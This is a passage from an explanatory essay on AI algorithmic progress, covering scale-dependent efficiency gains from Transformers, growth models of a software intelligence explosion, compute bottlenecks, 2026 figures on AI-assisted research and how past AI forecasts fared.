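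The gains from individual improvements also didn't multiply when the improvements were combined. Gundlach's team built a "Retro" Transformer by reversing four of the improvements at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying the gains gives a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but the measured increase was 7.9-fold.

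The measured gain from the four improvements depends on the method. Curves fitted through models of many sizes give a 1.33-fold gain. When Gundlach's team compared individual training runs instead, the gain was 2.7-fold, not far below the prediction. For the LSTM, comparing individual runs lowered the gain to 5.9-fold, further from the prediction.

Gundlach's team suggests that old components work badly in modern designs. For example, putting a Model T engine into a modern car may produce a worse car than the Model T, which would lead someone to overestimate how much the engine alone has improved.

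Another set of experiments fits this explanation. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added improvements to a scaled-down GPT-2, an older design, instead of removing them from a modern one. They tested layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data inside the chip. In a model with about 50 million parameters, the separate gains multiplied to 3.65, and the three changes together gave a gain of 3.48. In one with about 110 million, the figures were 1.92 and 1.80. So multiplying the separate gains came close to the combined gain when the changes were added to the kind of model they were invented for.

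Sanderson and colleagues called these three changes "compute-independent", meaning that they help about equally at any scale. Their results don't support the label very well, since the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. They also tested two "compute-dependent" changes, which need a lot of compute to improve efficiency. Both had gains below 1, meaning that they reduced efficiency, but the loss was smaller in the larger model. Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger. Multi-query attention, which mainly saves memory when a finished model is running, went from 0.67 to 0.93.

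Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Sanderson's team also stopped every run after 50,000 training steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish learning. The experiments do show that small tests can be misleading, because a change's apparent benefit or harm may fade with scale.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

For their scaling experiment, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted this formula to the best results of each design:

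L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C the training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The exponent a sets how quickly the avoidable loss, meaning everything above 1.9, falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of the modern Transformer's avoidable loss and 14% of the LSTM's.

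The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the component changes between them shift the curve without making it much steeper. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter, so the LSTM falls further behind at lower target losses. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute level of the original 2017 Transformer, the fitted curves imply a 77-fold gain.

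The exponents determine how fast the gain grows. To match a Transformer, an LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's, so it grows with the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the gain about 2.4 times as large.

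Estimates of the Transformer's gain may vary so much because the gain depends on scale, in which case there is no single correct figure. Ho and colleagues found a factor of 7.2 across models of many sizes, while Sanderson and colleagues calculated a factor of 20 to 50 from the translation results in the paper that introduced the Transformer.

Gundlach's team identified one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla study from DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and data at about the same rate. Gundlach's team calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule would waste if Chinchilla's formula for loss is correct, but did not test this with training runs. They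 calculated that the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule is about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they use for 2023.

They then extended all the curves to that budget to reconstruct the progress made since 2012.

| Source of progress | Gain | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
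| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. That total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Gundlach's team suggests that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in the slopes or many small innovations could explain the difference.

Progress was much smaller for small models. At a loss of 5.3, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, and it rises to only about 76-fold after including published estimates for better data, tokens and one further design change. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach's team estimates that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain they expect from a decade of Moore's law.

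### How one invention can look like steady progress

A single invention can produce years of measured progress if its advantage grows with scale, as merge sort's does on longer lists. Suppose researchers replace method A with method B, which is ten times as efficient at today's scale, and B's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If developers increase their compute tenfold every two years, B's advantage over A will double every two years, even if nobody invents anything else.

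| Year | Compute | Efficiency relative to A | Efficiency relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 2 | 10 | 20× | 1× |
| 4 | 100 | 40× | 1× |
| 6 | 1,000 | 80× | 1× |

Efficiency grows 41% a year when measured against A but does not grow when measured against B. If developers stop increasing their compute in year 4, the gain over A, which had looked like the result of steady invention, stays at 40-fold.

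Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect with realistic numbers. They considered a series of increasingly large Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. They assumed that this design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the efficiency of the series doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, but it grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs.

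Forecasters can easily count such a gain twice. They do this if they extend a curve that shows how Transformers improve with compute and also multiply compute by an efficiency trend measured against LSTMs, because the curve already includes Transformers' steeper slope.

### How far the small experiments can stretch

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiment used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is almost five orders of magnitude larger. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated even further, because on these figures an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with the 2023 budget, about a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiment. Even the 29-fold gain probably involves some extrapolation, since the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need several times the compute of the largest run to reach that loss.

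Small errors in the slopes greatly change the result over such distances. Gundlach's team made the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves' measured height at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 22,000-fold estimate. When they let that height change, the gain ranged from 17-fold to 2.16-million-fold, but this test also alters losses they had measured, so the narrower range is more informative. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case. The paper's first version put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure.

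In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and warns against relying too much on one paper, though he thinks scale dependence is important. He also points out that AI capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that this is easier to explain by better data than by a scale-dependent design.

The LSTM baseline is another weak point. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between them. Gundlach's team used a single-layer LSTM and checked that a two-layer version did worse at every size. They also left out dropout, a standard technique, after finding that it raised the loss of a small LSTM from 5.9 to 6.5. On the other hand, the experiment's texts were only 128 tokens long, which may have made the gap look smaller, since earlier research found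 that Transformers scale better than LSTMs by making use of long contexts.

The xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, scales very well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with a Transformer similar to Meta's Llama 2 in 672 training runs, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across the whole range. It has many features that the old LSTM lacked, including a memory that can process tokens in parallel during training. The historical gap between the old LSTM and the Transformer could therefore still be real, but it wouldn't prove that only attention can provide a steep scaling curve. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, so an independent comparison would be useful.

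### Can a new design change the slope?

Before these experiments, most researchers thought that design changes shift a scaling curve without making it steeper. Liu and Gore (2026) still defend a version of this view in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponents, which set the curve's steepness, are fixed by general features of today's language models, such as the way many layers average out one another's errors. Better data and designs improve only the coefficients, which set the curve's height. They allow that a different class of models could have better exponents, so the switch from LSTMs to Transformers does not necessarily contradict their view.

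Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report a change in scaling slope between Transformer designs in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They added layers partway through training, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and may need less depth early on. For a fair comparison, they worked out the best settings for each design separately. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard Transformer.

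They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest budget they had used to fit their curves. Its loss matched the curve's prediction, which put the gain at 1.8-fold. They project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP. Chen and colleagues therefore provide evidence for scale-dependent gains, using far more compute than Gundlach's team had. But their gain grows only about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, while the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grows 2.4-fold, so their work doesn't confirm the size of the historical effect.

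The gain from the mixture-of-experts design may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that compare the design with ordinary Transformers. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grows with compute. If either is right, the constant twofold gain that Gundlach's team assumed is too low, and progress measured against ordinary Transformers was not zero.

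### Better data as an alternative explanation

Gundlach's team measured how well models predict text from one fixed collection, so they couldn't test improvements in the training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested such improvements in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, with public text collections from the same years, and trained models using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because a model's loss on one text collection isn't comparable with its loss on another.

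Newer recipes brought a 3.7-fold efficiency gain over the six years, and newer data brought a 12-fold gain. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is about a third of the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply in compute, so the joint figure is the safer estimate of the total gain.

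These results are compatible with those of Gundlach's team, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs. Both experiments found that later changes to the Transformer design brought modest gains in small models.

The data gains may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful data selection because they can't absorb much text, whereas large ones may do better with a bigger dataset of lower average quality. They also point out that many design changes made it possible to train large models at all, for example by keeping training stable. Such changes show little benefit in experiments on small models.

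Neither experiment covers post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Forethought expects this method to depend on scale, because a weak model rarely succeeds, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence.

### What slower compute growth would do to forecasts

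If efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute growth also slows measured algorithmic progress. The table extends the earlier example, in which transformative AI requires 1,000 times today's effective compute and efficiency triples each year as long as physical compute grows fivefold a year. The forecaster measures both the requirement and the efficiency against the same older method.

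| Yearly growth of physical compute | Gains independent of scale | Half of the gain (in logs) depends on scale | All of the gain depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2× | 3.9 years | 4.7 years | 5.9 years |
| None | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | Never, without new methods |

The three assumptions give different forecasts only if compute growth departs from its old rate, so a forecaster can't determine from the historical trend alone which one is right. The forecast also depends on the reference method. If the 1,000-fold requirement refers to today's methods, gains that depend entirely on scale add nothing, and the wait is 4.3 years even with fivefold growth.

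Data improvements and small design changes have produced some gains at fixed scale, but the experiments don't support assuming that efficiency would keep tripling if compute stopped growing. Using the first version of the MIT results, Forethought calculates that efficiency grew 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when compute rises over the period, but only 155-fold when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Future gains at fixed compute may be slower still, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which can happen only once.

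If gains didn't depend on scale, a small developer would benefit from each invention as much as a large one, and a legal limit on the size of training runs would steadily lose its effect. If efficiency tripled every year, then after five years a model trained at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the original methods. Sanderson's team argues more modestly that restrictions on chips can't stop all progress, because some improvements work even in small models. Their experiments support that conclusion but don't show how fast such progress would be.

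If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a limit on training runs would stay effective for longer. But governments would find it harder to hold back better algorithms while letting compute grow, since the algorithms' advantage would be larger and easier to notice. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. It also argues that scale dependence could either raise or lower a forecast of progress at constant compute. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline rates imply, which would lower the forecast. But if each new scale opens up methods that didn't work before, the record from smaller scales is a weaker guide to how many remain to be found, so the forecast could also rise.

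## How research effort turns into algorithmic progress

The intelligence explosion Grace had in mind would begin once AI systems took over the research people do now. Better algorithms would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find still better algorithms. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines, unquestionably leading to an intelligence explosion.

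Forecasters call this process a software intelligence explosion if it needs no additional chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60% chance it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance it would compress more than ten. Nobody has seen AI systems run this research without people, so such guesses depend heavily on how much progress extra research effort has produced in the past.

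### A growth model for software efficiency

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a formula for how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make efficiency grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the software is four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it half as fast.

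The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If research input keeps growing at a steady rate, efficiency eventually doubles r times for every doubling of input. If r is 0.8 and the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency would grow 74% a year. Human researchers can therefore sustain exponential progress even as ideas get harder to find, as long as their number keeps growing at a steady rate.

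AI researchers would change this because their number depends on A. If they all run on a fixed stock of chips and efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many. With A in place of I, the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, which puts r above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

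| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3.3 years |

If r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after 41 months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would have to fall at some point, but the formula alone doesn't show when.

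According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad considers an intelligence explosion unlikely partly because researchers find the easy improvements first. The formula already includes this effect, since β is positive in every row of the table. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they outweigh the benefit of more researchers, so the dispute is about the size of r.

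The formula also simplifies how better software affects research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Each unit of compute supplies more AI research, and the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks. Efficiency gains that have only the first effect could leave people as the bottleneck.

### Estimates from chess, vision, solvers and language models

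The chess engine Stockfish provides the best data. Its developers test every proposed change on Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of games. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. To track efficiency, they converted 255 measurements of the engine's Elo rating between 2013 and 2024 into the speed-up that would have produced the same gain. They fitted a version of the formula that allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

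They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above 1. If research input grew with efficiency and these exponents held, progress would fade very slowly, with each doubling taking only about 6% longer than the one before. Ten doublings would take about 13 times as long as the first, compared with about 25 times in the table's row for 0.8. The two differ because λ and β are both much smaller here, and r determines whether progress speeds up or fades but not how quickly.

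A simpler way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For Stockfish, these rates were 55% and 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4. This estimate is above the threshold and almost three times the fitted value, which is below it. The method works only if both quantities have grown steadily for long enough to settle into a stable relation.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an overall rate of improvement, so they combined it with broad prior assumptions about the exponents. They measured research input by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

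| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it, and that estimate has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time rather than taking it from measured solving times. They assumed that hardware speed doubles every two years and relied on the claim by Fichte's team that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Grace found that solving times on repeated competition problems took a little over three years to halve. With that rate and the same growth in the number of authors, the simple ratio would fall from 4.2 to about 2.6.

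In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and eight colleagues applied the simple ratio to language models. They took efficiency and research input both to be tripling every year, which gives an r of 1. The result depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If research input triples but efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho judged in 2026, r is 2.1. With the 2.5-fold yearly growth they attribute to Gundlach's team for the largest models, r is 0.83, and with the 1.5-fold growth for small models it is 0.37.

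The evidence is therefore compatible with r above 1, in which case better AI would make progress accelerate, and with r below 1, in which case progress would fade.

### Why research input is hard to measure

Researchers can run an old program to see how fast it is, but they have no similar test for how much effort went into improving it. Erdil and colleagues point out that someone studying computer chess could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world working on game programs. Suppose the first group grows from ten people to 160 while the second grows from 1,000 to 2,000, and efficiency doubles four times. Then r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort, is 1 using the narrow count and 4 using the broad one. Narrow counts tend to grow much faster when a field is new, because they start from almost nothing.

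Counting people also leaves out the computers they use. If compute for experiments grew faster than the number of authors, research input grew faster than the table assumes, and r is lower than it appears. The best estimate of r, from Stockfish, counts automated tests instead of people, so it reflects the return to running more experiments more than the return to having more researchers think about them.

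Progress can also increase research effort, because people may join a field that is improving quickly. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to separate this from the effect of research effort on progress.

Even long records can contain little information. Erdil and colleagues re-examined 67 years of data on American productivity and the number of researchers, which earlier economists had used to argue that ideas are getting harder to find. Because both series rose so steadily together, the 67 observations were worth only about three independent ones for estimating λ and β separately. They estimated r at about 0.25, well below most of the software estimates, but could not show with statistical confidence that research input had affected productivity at all.

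According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill argue in a 2025 newsletter that the debate over a software intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They recommend experiments over further analysis of historical records.

### Hanson's conjecture about hardware

Faster computers may have been a large part of the research that the growth model treats as the source of better algorithms. In 2013, Robin Hanson asked why algorithms and hardware had improved at such similar rates in Grace's data and other records. Huge companies develop hardware through tightly coordinated internal research, while algorithms come from many small groups of specialists who watch and copy one another. He thought it would be odd for such different processes to progress equally fast by chance.

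Hanson suggested that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore on the computers of the time. As computers improve, researchers can explore more ideas, and some of these beat the best existing method. Chips had almost stopped getting faster at running steps one after another but were still getting better at running many at once, so he made the testable prediction that parallel algorithms would keep improving while progress on others slowed. He also concluded that software was less likely to make huge gains by improving itself.

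The Stockfish data give the conjecture some support, because the number of automated tests helped predict how fast the engine improved. Sherry and Thompson's textbook algorithms fit it less well, since improvements became rarer after the 1970s even as computers became much faster. But they aren't a fair test, because mathematicians can often find such algorithms without running experiments, and many were already optimal.

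Hanson later added another possible mechanism, in which researchers already know a better algorithm but adopt it only once computers have grown, because its large fixed overhead makes it useless on small ones. If so, even many more researchers would not help much without larger computers. The Transformer's gains similarly depend on scale.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for scale-dependent progress. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing and so looked for such methods. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for and find gains that don't need more compute. The historical record can't show how many such gains exist, because the largest developers have never had to work with fixed compute for long.

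### Whether researchers can replace compute

AI researchers write code and analyse results, but they also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments. If every new idea needs an experiment of a fixed size and the chips are already fully used, even a thousand times as many researchers could not test ideas any faster without more chips.

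How serious this bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, research labour and compute have to increase together, as cars and drivers do. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The table uses a standard economic formula that gives labour and compute equal weight to show how much total research effort grows when only labour increases.

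| Increase in labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| 1,000× | 1× | 2× | 32× | 330× |
| 1,000,000× | 1× | 2× | 1,000× | 320,000× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for the feedback loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1 for progress to explode. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, because a 1% increase in labour raises effective research effort by only about 0.5%. If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a human team of constant size would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

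To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes.

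Whitfill and Wu's second model accounts for the growing size of AI models. Small experiments can mislead, so researchers also need experiments close to the frontier, which become more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, they estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would contribute nothing without more experiments.

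The same 27 observations therefore support both an explosion and a complete bottleneck, depending on how the researchers define compute. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right, and the data are too weak to show which is. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The later estimate of 90% for experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute for the same company and year. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor for every company and year, σ would not be affected, but it would be if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption is especially damaging for the second model, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year.

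Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that extra labour can make better use of compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing the most promising ones and testing ideas on small models first. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a frontier experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. A fixed improvement like this would raise the limit that compute places on progress, but not remove it. To remove it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, which may be difficult for changes whose benefit depends on scale.

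Better algorithms can reduce the compute an experiment needs, but Whitfill and Wu point out that they also make the largest models more capable for the same compute. If the relevant experiment is always one at the frontier, a tenfold efficiency gain raises the frontier but doesn't change how many experiments a company can run with the same compute.

A stronger reply is that compute will not stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This would ease the bottleneck, but only as fast as companies can raise money and build data centres, which makes fast progress over several years more plausible than an explosion within months.

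### Limits to working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, a million researchers might not do a million times as much useful research as one. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models extrapolate too far on this point. In the formula above, multiplying the number of researchers by a given factor always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If efficiency currently doubles every eight months and λ is 1, a million times as many researchers would double it in 21 seconds. If λ is 0.5, they would need about six hours. Both figures are hard to believe because a single training run can take weeks.

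Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, attributes the limit partly to experiments and partly to coordination. Training steps must run in sequence, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide the work, avoid repeating each other and learn from each other's results. AI systems doing research might coordinate much better than people, because a developer can start each copy with the same knowledge. But identical copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

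He calls the tools and methods that let researchers work at the same time "parallelization technology". If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the algorithms improve, an explosion still happens, only later. If it improves more slowly than the algorithms, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

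In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He has no estimate of how fast parallelization technology improves, so his argument supports wider uncertainty, not a particular delay. He proposes giving the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and smaller groups of AI agents and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would separate the slowdown caused by crowding from the slowdown caused by the problem getting harder, which are combined in historical data.

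### Signs of faster AI research in 2026

By 2026, companies were publishing figures on how much research work AI systems were doing. Most of these figures come from developers with a commercial interest in the result. Cunningham and colleagues collected the company figures below and METR's survey, and the last row comes from Epoch AI.

| Measure | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up from Claude, Anthropic's AI model | About 4× | Self-reported by Anthropic |
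| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8× as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of research compute used for running coding models internally | 100× in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI |
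| Technical workers' estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4–2× | METR survey, self-reported by workers |
| Working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code | About 8% in the second quarter of 2026, against 2% a year earlier | Epoch AI's analysis of the code |

All the trends point upwards, but none of these figures measures how much faster algorithms improve. Engineers may merge eight times as many lines because AI writes longer code or because they now automate tasks they would once have skipped. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is in a share, which can't exceed 100%, so the share must have started at 1% or less and could still be small. People are also poor judges of their own speed-up, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They report that on tests of AI research, recent models generally beat people given eight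 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the combined benchmark scale by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles effective research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

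To estimate the actual gain per point, they started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold speed-up over those 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it only roughly applies to Opus 4.8. METR's survey figures would put the gain at only 2–4% per point.

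A loop below this threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency would lead to a little over half of another doubling, and that gain would lead to a smaller one. If those values stayed constant, steady growth in staff and compute would eventually produce algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. Progress would still depend on those inputs continuing to grow.

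The conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself without outside inputs depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Someone who accepts both Ho's tenfold estimate and the fourfold speed-up should conclude that the acceleration is already self-sustaining. But there are good reasons to doubt this combination. Part of the tenfold gain may come from copying stronger models, the speed-up is probably exaggerated, and developers have recently increased their research input by running many more AI agents, which lowers r.

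Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since neither of those early models could speed up AI research. An average over 16 points may therefore understate the gain from the next few.

Crossing the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. Total compute falls by just under half, and further work on that process achieves almost nothing until someone improves the other one. AI research agents may be most useful for tasks where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making existing code run faster, but some of those tasks leave limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's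 capacity can at most double in speed.

The gains may also be confined to certain abilities. An AI system could become very good at optimising algorithms and raising benchmark scores while improving slowly at work that is harder to check, such as deciding which research questions matter. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would show up first in software and mathematics, while much of the economy could still need advances that depend on better data or on experience outside a computer.

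## How past forecasts about AI have fared

Forecasters still largely have to judge how big the feedback loop is and when it might matter, so the accuracy of past judgements is relevant. Grace's 2013 survey provides an early test because she recorded what experts thought about progress in language and vision, two fields that neural networks have since transformed.

### A slowdown that ended

The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in 2012 that, with important exceptions, the best software for most vision and language tasks tends to level off considerably below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. In an email that Grace quotes, he said that work on a task usually starts with a trivial rule that does fairly well, such as matching a pronoun to the most recent noun it could refer to, which is right about 75–80% of the time. Moderate effort then brings a clear gain, and huge amounts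 of data and statistics bring a little more, after which returns diminish steeply. Also in 2012, the speech researcher Roger K. Moore judged that error rates in software for transcribing conversations were approaching a floor, with 20–50% of words wrong.

Both judgements now look wrong. In October 2016, researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from about 15% in 2012, when the winner's rivals had 25%, to below 4% in 2015. By 2019, language models scored above 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of pronoun puzzles designed to defeat simple rules like the one Davis described.

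The slowdown was real, but it was in the methods of the time. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence went from 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, which removed only a third of the remaining errors in 16 years. Davis had limited his claim to "the current state of things" and mentioned the recent success of Geoffrey Hinton's vision team as a startling exception. Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, told one of Grace's contacts that Hinton's team had used a well-established method. The new element was a very efficient program for graphics processors, which nobody could have predicted from the accuracy curve alone. It let the team train a model in about a week and spend eight months trying out improvements.

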